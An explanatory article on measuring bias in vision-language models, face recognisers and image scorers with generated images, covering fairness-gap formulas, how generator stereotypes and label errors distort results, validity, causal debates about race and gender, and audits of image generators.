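# Testing AI Models for Fairness with Generated Images

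## Why fairness tests use generated images

A fairness test for a vision model compares how the model treats pictures of different groups of people. In a simple version, a researcher shows the model a male cook and a female cook in similar kitchens and asks which of them earns more. The pictures don't contain the answer, so a model that picks the man in most such pairs is responding to gender or to something else in the pictures that varies with gender. Many of these tests use pictures of people who don't exist, made by an image generator, which is a model that produces pictures from a text description or from random input.

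In *VIGNETTE*, Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) built more than 30 million side-by-side pairs of generated people and asked three models questions such as "Who should I hire as a cook?" or, for plain portraits, which person was wealthy. They acknowledge that the image generator may have its own biases, and that these may affect the results. *Strike a POSE* (2026), an audit of image generators, found that women were drawn younger than men in 79 of 80 combinations of occupation and generator, although no prompt mentioned age. If the woman in a pair looks five years younger than the man, a model that guesses she earns less may be reacting to her age rather than her gender.

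### Generators and the models under test

A text-to-image generator learns from a very large number of captioned pictures. The training data for *Mage-Flow* (2026), a recent generator, was filtered from roughly 10 billion image–text pairs to about 1.3 billion. In the most common kind of training, software adds random noise to a picture and adjusts the generator's parameters until it can recover the picture from the noisy version with the help of the caption. After enough repetitions, the generator can start from pure noise and a new caption and produce a picture that resembles training pictures with similar captions. A prompt such as "a cook in a kitchen" doesn't specify age, clothing, light or expression, so the generator fills them in based on patterns in its training images.

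The tests cover three main types of model. A vision-language model (VLM) takes both images and text as input. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) separates generative VLMs such as LLaVA, which write an answer, from dual-encoder models such as CLIP, which measure how well an image and a text match. A face recogniser turns each face into a list of numbers and matches two images as the same person if their lists are close enough. An image scorer gives an image a single number for quality, appeal or fit to a description.

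Developers also use scorers to build image generators. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes their use in filtering training data, fine-tuning generators and choosing among finished pictures. *Lens* (2026), for instance, discarded every training image that scored below 3 on an aesthetic predictor. A researcher who tests a scorer on generated pictures may therefore be using pictures that a similar scorer helped to shape.

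### The fairness gap

A fairness gap is the difference between groups in a model's error rate or output on a specific task. The calculation depends on whether the task has a right answer.

Take a classifier that examines pictures of skin and flags melanoma. Its true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of real melanomas that it flags. With TP for the melanomas it catches and FN for those it misses, the gap between groups A and B is

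$$\text{TPR}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \Delta_{\text{TPR}}=\text{TPR}_A-\text{TPR}_B .$$

Suppose a test set holds 100 melanomas on men and 100 on women, and the classifier flags 90 of the men's and 80 of the women's. Its true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is 0.90 for men and 0.80 for women. The difference is 0.10, and the classifier misses women's melanomas twice as often as men's. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) compares recall between genders in this way as a measure of "equality of opportunity". *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025) applies the TPR difference to 81,600 generated skin images. For one classifier, MelaNet, the difference was 0.0115 by sex and 0.1322 by skin type.

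Other questions have no right answer that a picture could supply. MCML (2025), the Munich Center for Machine Learning, describes a test in which researchers ask a VLM whether the person shown is suited to a job and allow "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". The gap is then a difference in output:

$$\Delta_{\text{yes}}=P(\text{yes}\mid A)-P(\text{yes}\mid B).$$

If the model answers "yes" for 62 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women, the gap is 0.14, or 14 percentage points. When the model must choose between two people, as with the cooks, the gap is the share of pairs in which it picks the man minus the share in which it picks the woman. If it picks the man in 65 of 100 pairs, the gap is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. For a scorer, the gap is the difference in average score. Abdel Magid and colleagues express this difference in standard deviations so that scorers with different scales can be compared. With more than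 two groups, researchers often report the range, which is the highest group average minus the lowest.

Refusals complicate these tests because papers handle them differently. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) asked whether the person in a generated picture was wealthy or poor, and scored "wealthy" as 1, "poor" as −1 and a refusal as 0. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) excluded the 19.2% of comparisons in which the model refused or changed its pick when the two pictures swapped places. A model that often refuses can therefore show a small gap under the first method and contribute almost no data under the second.

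Calling an output gap unfair also requires an argument. Fraser and Kiritchenko accept two kinds of unbiased behaviour on an ambiguous picture. In the first, the model declines to choose or chooses at random. In the second, it relies on a real cue, such as a business suit, but its answers have the same distribution for every gender and skin colour shown in that suit. The second standard only makes sense if the suit is the same in every picture, which is why generated images look attractive.

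### Reasons for generating the images

First, many of the photographs needed for fairness tests are hard to find. Raj and colleagues wanted images of people from more than 160 social groups, with each group shown doing 75 activities, from programming to weaving. They looked at existing collections of real activity pictures and found too few groups, too few activities and many poor-quality images. A researcher would need dozens of usable photographs of Sikh women welding metal, for example, and dozens more for every other combination of group and activity. An image generator needs only one line of text for each combination.

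Researchers can also make group sizes equal in a generated set through their prompts. *SynthFaces* (2026) labelled existing face datasets with an automatic classifier and reports that all of them were heavily skewed towards certain groups. Without prompts that specify the balance, generated images may be just as skewed as the photographs. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) includes one man and one woman for each of 64 occupations, but 73.9% of the images in an earlier Midjourney batch, whose prompts did not name a gender, showed men.

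The strongest reason is probably control over the scene. Chen and colleagues point out that in photographs, background, clothing, pose and lighting may all vary with race and gender, so a difference in a model's answers has several possible causes. Fraser and Kiritchenko tried to keep these features constant. They generated one acceptable picture of a scene, then used Midjourney's variation command until they had a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman in nearly the same setting. The four images form a matched set, a group meant to differ only in the attribute under test. Fraser and Kiritchenko checked each set by hand and accepted small, unavoidable differences in the background. For part of *VLBiasBench*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) used simple half-body portraits so that details such as a nurse's uniform could not reveal an occupation.

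Generators can also supply pictures that photographers rarely take. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) uses images of faceless or obscured figures at work, with 60 images for most occupations. A human annotator discarded any image that showed a sign of gender, so a model that calls one of the remaining figures "he" has no visual evidence for it.

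Generated images also help with privacy and consent. People in scraped photographs rarely agreed to appear in a test about whether they look poor or criminal, and Raj and colleagues generated their images partly to avoid using real individuals. The protection is only partial. *Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis* (2026), which replaces photographs of protesters with generated ones, warns that re-identification remains possible, especially if other information leaks. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) notes that publicly released generators sometimes reproduce their training images. A generated test set also does nothing for the people whose pictures were used to train the generator.

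Privacy law makes real faces even harder to use. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of biometric data used to identify a person and of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. A fairness test of a face recogniser needs both kinds of data about the same people. In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to obtain a written release before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry. Generated faces avoid most of these problems because they don't belong to real people, though one that closely resembles a real person could raise the same problems.

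Finally, the test images should not have been in the tested model's training data. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) explains that a model trained on test items may score well from memory, so the score no longer measures the ability in question. Wang and colleagues chose generated images partly to avoid this problem. The advantage fades once a test set is public, since later models may train on it. Even before then, it is weaker than it looks, because the image generator and the tested model may have learned from many of the same web images and so may share the same associations.

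### Validity belongs to the claim

A benchmark is a dataset together with a scoring rule. It is more accurate to call the claim someone draws from its score valid or invalid than to say this of the benchmark itself, as researchers often do. Branford and Kraft quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, for whom the problem of validity arises whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of a quality that can't be measured directly. Social bias is such a quality. The 14-point gap above supports the claim "this model answered yes more often for these men than for these women" with hardly any further assumptions, but the claim "this model would disadvantage women who apply for jobs" needs many more, several of which have names in measurement theory.

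Content validity is whether an evaluation covers the full scope of a concept or only a part that is easy to measure (Caban, 2026, *Measurement Without Validity*). Raj and colleagues left out groups without a recognisable visual marker, which excludes most of what one might want to know about sexual orientation or mental illness. Their results can support claims about bias towards visible identities, but not about "social bias" in general.

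Convergent validity is the extent to which different measures of the same thing agree. Raj and colleagues repeated their hiring questions about cooking and programming on real photographs and found similar selection rates for most groups, with some large mismatches. Agreement is stronger evidence when the two measures have little else in common. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models and found that benchmarks with a similar design sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. Two test sets from one generator could agree simply because they share that generator's quirks.

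Discriminant validity requires that a measure of bias not closely follow something else, such as general ability. Wang and colleagues asked 17 VLMs to write stories about generated people and compared how positive the stories were for different groups. InstructBlip-flan-t5-xxl had the smallest range across races, 0.014 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its answers were extremely brief, and they attributed its apparent fairness partly to limited comprehension. Desai and colleagues found a related problem in BBQ, a text benchmark for bias. Its accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do.

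A result has external validity if it holds for other people, images and settings, especially those where people will use the model, so agreement between tests is not enough to establish it. Caban raises the same concern about AI agents tested with simulated users, who may not behave like real ones. With pictures of people, even changing the question can change the result. Chen and colleagues changed only the faces in real photographs and asked five VLMs which person appeared to earn more, and the answers favoured men. When they asked which person the user would feel more comfortable approaching, the answers favoured women. Neither test alone would support a general claim that the models favour men or women.

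### Five claims of different strength

A fairness estimate can be evidence for at least five claims, and an error in the test images weakens the evidence for some of them more than others.

| Claim | Example | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| A gap exists | The model's hiring answers differ between men and women | Neither chance nor accompanying features explain the whole difference |
| The gap has a given direction | The model favours men | The remaining errors are too small to reverse the sign |
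| Models rank in a given order | Model X has a larger gap than model Y | The errors do not change the order of the models |
| The gap has a given size | The model chooses men 14 points more often | The errors are close to zero, or someone has measured and removed them |
| No gap exists | The model treats men and women alike | The test could have detected any gap that matters, and no error has cancelled one out |

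Each claim also needs to state whether it applies only to the generated images or to real people too. The narrower claim is much easier to defend, and published results do not always make clear which is meant. In the skin lesion study, for example, MelaNet ranks as the fairest classifier by sex and by skin type, while a different classifier ranks first by age. The figure of 0.0115 is a size rather than a ranking, and predicting it for real patients requires a far more accurate generator than predicting the ranking does.

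The claims also have no strict order from weakest to strongest. A researcher may know that a model favours men without knowing whether it does so more than its competitors, and may sometimes rank two models correctly while misjudging the size of both biases. The claim about size is the easiest of the first four to get wrong, because any uncorrected error changes the measured size, even if it doesn't change the sign or the ranking.

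A test can easily miss a real gap, so it is hard to show that no gap exists. Suppose the melanoma classifier had flagged 85 of 100 cases in men and 85 of 100 in women. The measured gap is zero, but if the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval, the usual allowance for chance, extends about 10 percentage points either way. The data are therefore consistent with a true gap of eight points. With 10,000 cases in each group, the interval shrinks to about one point either way, and a generator can supply that many pictures cheaply. But the extra pictures reduce only the error due to chance. If the generator itself shifts the gap, the interval will be narrower but centered on the wrong value.

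## How a generator's stereotypes alter a measured gap

Suppose a researcher generates 500 pictures of men and 500 of women and asks a VLM whether each person is a high earner. The share of "yes" answers for the men depends on how the model answers for men in suits, men in overalls, men in offices and so on. It also depends on how many of the 500 pictures show a suit, overalls or an office. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* expresses this as an average over everything in the picture except gender. With o for the output, g for the group and b for a combination of accompanying features, the average is

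$$p(o\mid g)=\sum_b p(o\mid g,b)\,p(b\mid g).$$

The factor $p(o\mid g,b)$ is the probability that the tested model answers "yes" for someone from group g who appears with features b. The factor $p(b\mid g)$ is the share of group g's pictures that have those features. In a collection of photographs, that share depends on the photographers and on whoever selected their work. In a generated set, it depends on the generator, except where the prompt specifies the features.

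The measured gap is the difference between two such averages, one for group A and one for group B. A little algebra splits it into two parts:

$$\Delta=\underbrace{\sum_b \bar p(b)\,\big[p(o\mid A,b)-p(o\mid B,b)\big]}_{\text{response part}}+\underbrace{\sum_b \bar p(o\mid b)\,\big[p(b\mid A)-p(b\mid B)\big]}_{\text{picture part}}$$

A bar over a symbol means the average of the two groups' values. The response part comes from differences in the model's answers for men and women who appear with the same features. The picture part comes from differences in how often those features appear with men and with women. A test measures only the sum of the two parts. Labour economists use a closely related formula, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to split pay differences into those that come from different qualifications and those that remain when qualifications are equal.

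The formula doesn't include the number of pictures per group. Replacing a set of 700 pictures of men and 300 of women with 500 of each makes the estimate for women less noisy but doesn't change the gap being estimated. Prompts that fix the group sizes, such as those of Raj and colleagues, remove skew in who the pictures show, but the pictures may still portray the groups differently. The men may be better dressed or in tidier kitchens than the women, or older, as in *Strike a POSE*.

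### A false gap and a hidden one

Take a model that answers "high earner" for 80% of people in suits and 40% of everyone else, whatever their gender. The generator puts 70% of the men and 30% of the women in suits. The model then answers "high earner" for

$$0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.4=0.68$$

of the men and

$$0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.4=0.52$$

of the women. The measured gap is 16 points, although the model would give the same answers if every man and woman in the set swapped clothes.

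Suppose a model reacts to suits in the same way but also scores women 16 points lower. It is tested on images from another generator that reverses the suit shares, perhaps because its developers overcorrected the stereotype. The men score 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. The women would score 0.68 on their clothes alone, but the penalty lowers their score to 0.52, so the measured gap is zero. With the original suit shares, the gap would have been 32 points.

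| Tested model | Suits in the pictures | "Yes" for men | "Yes" for women | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores gender | 70% of men, 30% of women | 68% | 52% | 16 points |
| Marks women down by 16 points | 30% of men, 70% of women | 52% | 52% | 0 points |
| Marks women down by 16 points | 70% of men, 30% of women | 68% | 36% | 32 points |

When only one feature matters and the model reacts to it equally in both groups, the picture part equals the model's reaction to the feature multiplied by the difference between the groups in how often the feature appears. In the first example, this is 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. If either number is zero, the distortion disappears. For example, a face recogniser that crops away everything below the chin doesn't react to suits, so its results can't be affected by how often a generator shows each group wearing them.

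Small differences can add up. Suppose three features are each 20 points more common among the men, and each raises the share of "yes" answers by 20 points. Each feature then contributes four points to the gap, for a total of 12 if their effects simply add. A researcher can count suits, but *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* points out that some features, such as colour and background, are close to impossible to label completely. Some of the picture part of the gap therefore goes uncounted.

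In a perfectly matched set, every feature would appear equally often in both groups, so the picture part of the gap would be zero. The size of the gap would still depend on the generator. Suppose a model marks women down by 20 points when they wear suits and not at all otherwise. If the generator puts 70% of both groups in suits, the measured gap is 14 points. If it puts 30% in suits, the gap is 6 points. Each figure is correct for its own set of pictures, but it applies to a company's job applicants only if they wear suits about as often as the people in those pictures.

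### Wrong labels, repeated faces and missing scenes

Some generated pictures don't show the group that the prompt asked for. Suppose a share e of the pictures requested as men look like women, and the same share of those requested as women look like men. If the model answers "yes" for a share $p_A$ of pictures that really show men and $p_B$ of those that really show women, the measured gap is

$$\big[(1-e)p_A+e\,p_B\big]-\big[(1-e)p_B+e\,p_A\big]=(1-2e)(p_A-p_B).$$

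If 10% of the pictures meant to show each group show the other group, a true gap of 16 points is measured as 12.8. At 50%, the labels contain no information and the measured gap is zero. If the groups have different error rates, $e_A$ and $e_B$, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $1-e_A-e_B$. This kind of error makes a model look fairer than it is, but it can't reverse the direction of the gap unless the two error rates average more than 50%.

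Raj and colleagues had two annotators check 1,200 of their generated pictures. One judged that 116 (about 10%) failed to show the requested identity clearly, and the other rejected 97 (about 8%). The formula doesn't apply directly to these figures, because a failed picture of a Sikh man probably looks like a man of no obvious religion, not like a member of the group he is being compared with. The results for Sikh men then move towards those of a third group, which can shrink or widen the gap.

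The annotators also could not reliably tell the two identities apart in 249 of 1,200 side-by-side pairs, including 22 of the 75 pairs that contrasted gender. A tested model that did no better would be guessing in about a fifth of the pairs, which would shrink its measured preferences by about the same proportion.

A generator may also draw nearly the same woman again and again. A thousand pictures then contain much less evidence than a thousand different people would. If each face has m near-copies and ρ is the correlation between the model's answers to copies of one face, n pictures are worth

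$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose 1,000 pictures consist of 50 faces with 20 near-copies each, and ρ is 0.5. They are worth about 95 independent pictures, so the true confidence interval is more than three times as wide as one that assumes 1,000 separate people. Further copies of the same 50 faces could never raise the figure above 100. In face recognition, near-duplicates can also shift the gap itself. If two women who count as strangers in the test look almost identical, the recogniser will match them, and the test will record an error that is really the generator's.

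Generators make mistakes that cameras don't, such as misshapen fingers or skin without pores. If these are more common on dark skin, a skin lesion classifier may make more errors on dark skin because of flaws that real patients don't have. In the formula, an artifact is another accompanying feature b. Unlike a suit, it has no counterpart in real photographs, so the part of the gap that comes from artifacts is always an error. The annotators who checked Raj and colleagues' 1,200 pictures found ambiguous or confounding features in 228 and 221 of them. These totals don't show whether such flaws are more common for some identities than others, and the gap depends on that difference.

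Situations that the generator never produces are the hardest to correct for. If a feature has a share of zero, the formula gives no weight to how the model behaves when that feature is present, and reweighting cannot recover it. Raj and colleagues first tried to generate scenes with two people doing different things. The generators mixed up the activities and objects or left out requested features, so the researchers generated each person separately and joined the pictures side by side. Their results therefore contain no evidence about how a model judges two people interacting, such as a manager and an employee.

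The missing cases can change the measured gap substantially. Suppose a model's gap is 5 points in daylight and 30 points at night, and one in five real pictures is a night scene. The true average gap is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 points. A test using a generator that produces only daylight scenes would measure a gap of 5 points.

### Shared training data and components

The generator's habits and the tested model's reactions, which the examples so far treat as unrelated, are often related because both models may have learned from the same web images. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained a separate generator on each of three large image collections, then trained a classifier to identify which collection lay behind each generated picture. The classifier was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 82.0% on the original pictures and 33.3% for guessing.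 When they instead used one ready-made generator for all three collections and gave it only captions of the original pictures, accuracy was still 58.1%. They studied differences in scenes and objects, not social stereotypes, but their result makes it likely that a generator passes on much of what is distinctive about its training data.

This matters because the picture part is a sum of products. If the generator and the tested model have nothing in common, some of the features the generator gives more often to men will raise the model's ratings and others will lower them, so the products partly cancel. But if both learned from a collection in which wealthy people were mostly men in suits, the generator will tend to give men the features the tested model associates with wealth. Most of the products then have the same sign, so the test exaggerates the stereotype.

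In recognition tasks, shared data could have the opposite effect. If both models learned from only a few pictures of Sikh women, the generator may draw one standard version that the tested model recognises easily. The error rate for Sikh women would then be lower on generated images than on photographs, where Sikh women look much more varied.

Generators and tested models can also share components. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, process prompts with the text half of CLIP, while LLaVA processes pictures with the image half. An association that CLIP learned between "doctor" and men can then affect both the pictures and the answers.

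Using a second generator helps, but only with errors specific to the first. Raj and colleagues made most of their pictures with the generator FLUX, then made 100 more pairs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and repeated their hiring question about cooks. Because models still selected Chinese, Russian and obese people less often, Raj and colleagues conclude that the patterns don't come from one generator's artifacts. The evidence is limited, since 100 pairs contain only 200 people, spread over dozens of identities. FLUX and Gemini may also have learned the same stereotypes from the web, which would distort both sets of results in the same way. One of the tested models, Gemini 3 Flash, comes from the same developer as the second generator, so its result is the least independent.

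### When errors cancel between models

Researchers often care less about the size of one model's gap than about which of two models is fairer. It is tempting to think that a generator's errors don't matter for this purpose, because both models see the same pictures. Let d be the difference in suit shares between men and women, and let r be a model's reaction to suits. If the true gaps are $t_X$ and $t_Y$, the difference between the measured gaps is

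$$\Delta_X-\Delta_Y=(t_X-t_Y)+(r_X-r_Y)\,d.$$

The error cancels out only if both models react equally to suits. Suppose model X's scores change by 40 points for a suit but don't depend on gender, while model Y scores women 10 points lower regardless of clothing. With the 70% and 30% suit shares, X shows a gap of 16 points and Y a gap of 10, so X ranks as less fair even though its scores don't depend on gender. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* found that altering objects and backgrounds in real photographs could change models' ranks in this way.

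The effect of the generator's stereotypes is more likely to cancel out when comparing two versions of one model, before and after a change that affects only its response to gender. If the change also makes the model less sensitive to clothing, the measured improvement will include both effects. A model that shares training data with the generator may also respond more strongly than its competitors to the details the generator adds most often, so it may rank lower only because of the shared data.

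Label errors are easier to deal with because they multiply every model's gap by the same factor, $1-2e$, as long as the models see the same pictures and respond to the mislabelled ones as they would to any others of the group shown. The models' ranking and the ratio between any two gaps then stay the same, but small differences between models become harder to separate from chance.

### What counts as changing someone's race or gender

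All of these calculations assume that a suit can be separated from gender. Many researchers accept this and treat clothing, hair and setting as confounders, outside influences that a fair comparison has to remove. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* calls such features "spurious" and aims to isolate the direct effect of gender on the output. It also warns of "over-adjustment", in which a researcher removes so much that informative visual cues disappear too.

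The concept of a direct effect comes from causal inference, where the standard example is graduate admission at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. In computer scientist Judea Pearl's diagram of this case, sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department. Holding the department fixed isolates the direct effect, which Pearl equates with intentional discrimination. Putting a generated man and woman in identical suits similarly holds clothing fixed to isolate the direct effect of gender.

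Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this logic misunderstands what sex is. They compare it with religion. Going to Mass on Sunday and recognising the Pope are part of what being Catholic is, so being Catholic doesn't cause them the way a thrown rock breaks a window. One Catholic can stay at home on Sunday, but if all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturday instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does today. A diagram that lets a researcher change one practice while leaving the category intact therefore misrepresents the category.

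In their view, the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what sex means in our society. They argue that an admissions officer who rejects everyone with attached earlobes may be irrational or unkind, but discrimination law isn't concerned with this kind of wrong because attached earlobes have no social meaning. If sex were only a bodily trait, rejecting women would be no different. Rejecting women is different because of the same social patterns that a direct-effect analysis tries to hold fixed.

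Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, also reject the idea of race as a single fixed trait, but they draw a more practical conclusion, that race can be treated as a bundle of elements and researchers can study each one separately. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*, quotes examples, including skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status. Sen and Wasow propose two research designs. One exposes people to a racial cue and measures the effect, and the other varies a single element within one racial group. Both would work with generated pictures. A researcher could change only skin tone, or put the same Black woman in a suit and then in overalls, and report each result as the effect of that element, though no single result would be the effect of race as a whole.

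Tests that use pictures may only need to study perceived race. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) proposed studying perceived rather than actual race because no experiment can change a person's actual race. The proposal fits vision models well, since a model receives only the picture and the question. But it leaves open what a perception of race contains, which *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) examines. The paper cites an experiment in which people were more likely to categorise a face as white when it appeared with high-status clothing and as Black when it appeared with low-status clothing. If clothing helps to determine perceived race, controlling for it is what statisticians call a bad control, because holding clothing constant removes part of what the researcher meant to vary.

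*Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market* reports similar evidence from Brazil. It compares how 330,000 workers described their own race, how employers classified them, and how dark their skin was in photographs. Among workers with the same skin tone, employers were 10 percentage points more likely to classify university graduates as white.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann add that equalising one feature can make two people less alike in another respect. If a prosecutor reads that a Black man and a white man were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the location is the same but the white man's presence there is more surprising. Similarly, when a woman and a man wear identical welding gear, the woman is the more unusual sight, and a model may react to that. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that researchers have to decide which similarities ought to entitle people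 to equal treatment, a moral choice they can't make using statistics, but not that tests for discrimination are impossible.

Researchers who edit pictures with software face the same choice. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) presents software that infers the details of a picture that its listed attributes don't explain, changes one attribute, and redraws the picture with those details in place. A causal diagram determines which other attributes change as a result. If the diagram has an arrow from gender to hair length, changing a man into a woman may also lengthen the hair; without the arrow, the hair stays short. The paper also describes a trade-off between making the requested change faithfully and keeping the person recognisable.

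Raj and colleagues defend a looser approach. They specify the identity and the activity and let everything else vary, because strict control would make the pictures less realistic and representative. Their examples are a Sikh man's turban, a Muslim woman's hijab and a disabled person's wheelchair. Their annotators recorded how they recognised each identity, naming objects in about 900 of the 1,200 pictures and clothing in about 850, but skin tone in only about 750. Those figures partly reflect the choice of identities, which include firefighters and nurses as well as racial groups.

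The defence is convincing for the wheelchair, since without it the picture may no longer show a disabled person. It is much weaker for lighting or image sharpness, which no theory of race or gender includes. The hijab falls in between. Many Muslim women wear one and many don't, so if a generator puts one on every Muslim woman, the test measures reactions to hijabs.

Weinberger (2023) gives the main reply to the critics in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. He starts from an experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés under typically white or typically Black names. The experiment changed only the name, but it tested racial discrimination because employers treat names as signals of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this with a survey and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which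 are disproportionately common among Black Americans but weren't perceived as Black by respondents.

Weinberger accepts that race is a social construct but denies that this makes it identical to its signals. The high value of an original painting is also a social construct. A researcher can find out how much authenticity adds to the price by changing what buyers are told, without turning a forgery into an original.

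How well this works depends on the number of signals, and a résumé may have only one. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) rejects the counterfactual model of discrimination altogether. Weinberger discusses its example of a faulty test, in which a man and a woman wear the same dress to a job interview. A sensible version would give the man different clothes. It might also have to change his gestures, as a restaging of the first Clinton–Trump debate of 2016 suggests. Actors of the opposite gender repeated the candidates' words and gestures, and many in the audience liked the male "Clinton" less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. That doesn't show that viewers had treated Clinton fairly, because people may interpret the same smile differently on a man.

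Weinberger concedes that the causal question loses its meaning once the list of signals has no clear end. He also admits that his method can't separate race from class, because a researcher has to draw that line before choosing the signals. He still thinks giving up on causal tests would be worse, since the law must be able to distinguish rejection because of race from simple dislike. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* more cautiously recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causes often fail for race.

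By Weinberger's standard, causal claims about race or gender are easier to defend for a tightly cropped face, which is closer to the résumé, than for a full scene with clothes, posture and colleagues, which is closer to the interview. But cropped faces leave out most of what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider important.

Neither side should accept the 16-point gap from the suit example as a measurement of how the model treats real people. For a researcher who regards suits as a confounder, the correct gap is zero, because the model treats men and women in the same clothes alike. A researcher who regards clothing as part of gender should let it vary as it does among real people. If 50% of the men and 40% of the women whom the model will judge wear suits, the gap is 0.40 × 0.10, or four points. The other 12 points come from the generator exaggerating the difference in clothing.

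## What audits of image generators show

Most audits of image generators use prompts that don't name a group, such as "a photo of a surgeon", and count who appears. Those counts describe the defaults that ordinary users see, but a researcher who requests 500 male and 500 female surgeons has already overridden the default for gender. That researcher has more use for knowing how the generator draws men and women on request, and which people and situations it can't draw properly. An audit can measure how a generator draws each group by naming the group in the prompt and comparing the pictures.

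The generator's defaults still affect any attribute the prompt doesn't specify. For example, a test that uses images generated from the prompt "a female surgeon" mostly covers women of the generator's default race and age.

### Who appears when the prompt names no group

Two 2023 audits are the usual starting point. *Stable Bias*, by Sasha Luccioni and colleagues, covered 150 occupations. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) summarises the audit's result as pervasive male and white dominance. In the second audit, Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that images generated from prompts for occupations and traits exaggerated existing gender and racial disparities. They also found that explicitly asking for the opposite of a stereotype had limited effect, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026).

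Gupta and Brown compared four versions of Stable Diffusion to see whether they had improved. They prompted each version for pictures of people in 20 occupations, using five neutral phrasings, and made 2,000 pictures per version. DeepFace, a program that estimates gender, race and age from a face, labelled 76.4% of the 8,000 people as men. The share was 77.0% for version 1.5, 77.3% for 2.1 and 81.0% for SDXL. It fell to 70.1% for the newest version, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but that version's results also varied most with the phrasing of the prompt. Women hold 48% of science jobs in the United States but made up only 1% to 18% of the generated scientists, depending on the version.

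Commercial generators no longer all default to the same gender. Balestri used four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", to generate 1,600 pictures with each of two models, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Gemini was also the second generator in Raj and colleagues' hiring test. DeepFace labelled 93.7% of the people in Gemini's pictures as women and 70.6% of those in GPT's as men. A small change in wording could reverse GPT's result. It drew men in 99.2% of pictures for "a human being" but in only 27.5% for "someone". About 96% of the people were labelled White, and the average apparent age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT.

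Developers' corrections may explain part of the change since 2023. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025) found that DALL-E 3 favoured women, possibly because OpenAI rewrites prompts in the background. Users can add their own instructions, but the same wording can't be relied on to balance pictures from different generators. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a pilot study of five occupations, such instructions made Imagen 4.0's pictures much more diverse and DALL-E 3's only slightly more so, while Grok-2 Image often overcorrected and produced uniform groups.

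Counting one attribute at a time can also hide missing combinations of attributes. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 neutral portraits with each of eight open models, four Western and four Chinese, and labelled them with FairFace, another face classifier. In six models, more than 80% of the faces appeared to be between 20 and 39. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew 17.2% women, 13.9% Black people and 97.4% people under 40. If these traits were independent, 2.3% of its faces would have been young Black women, but only 0.6% were. Four of the eight models drew no young Black women. Most of the Chinese models also drew too few Asian faces to match China's population, even with Chinese prompts. Kolors, a Chinese model, drew 46.2% women for the English prompt and 0.3% for a gender-neutral Chinese one.

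Wei and colleagues then added one of six emotion words to the prompt, for 56,000 faces in total. With "disgusted", the share of White faces rose from 49.0% to 81.4% and the share of Asian faces fell from 26.3% to 2.1%. With "angry", the share of people aged 40 to 59 rose from 7.5% to 53.8%. The share of men rose with all four negative emotions, including sadness and fear, which people more often associate with women.

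### How generators draw a named group

The emotion figures show which groups appear for a given emotion. A test that names the group in the prompt requires knowing which expressions appear for that group, which can't be inferred from these figures. For example, a generator could draw mostly men for "an angry person" and still give men and women the same expression when the prompt mentions only gender.

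The figures do matter for a test that combines emotion and gender, as in "an angry man" and "an angry woman". The prompt fixes gender, but the word "angry" can still change age and race, and may change them more for one gender than the other. Wei and colleagues, who estimated attractiveness with automatic classifiers, found that the word "disgusted" raised the share of faces rated low in attractiveness by 9.1 percentage points more among women than among men.

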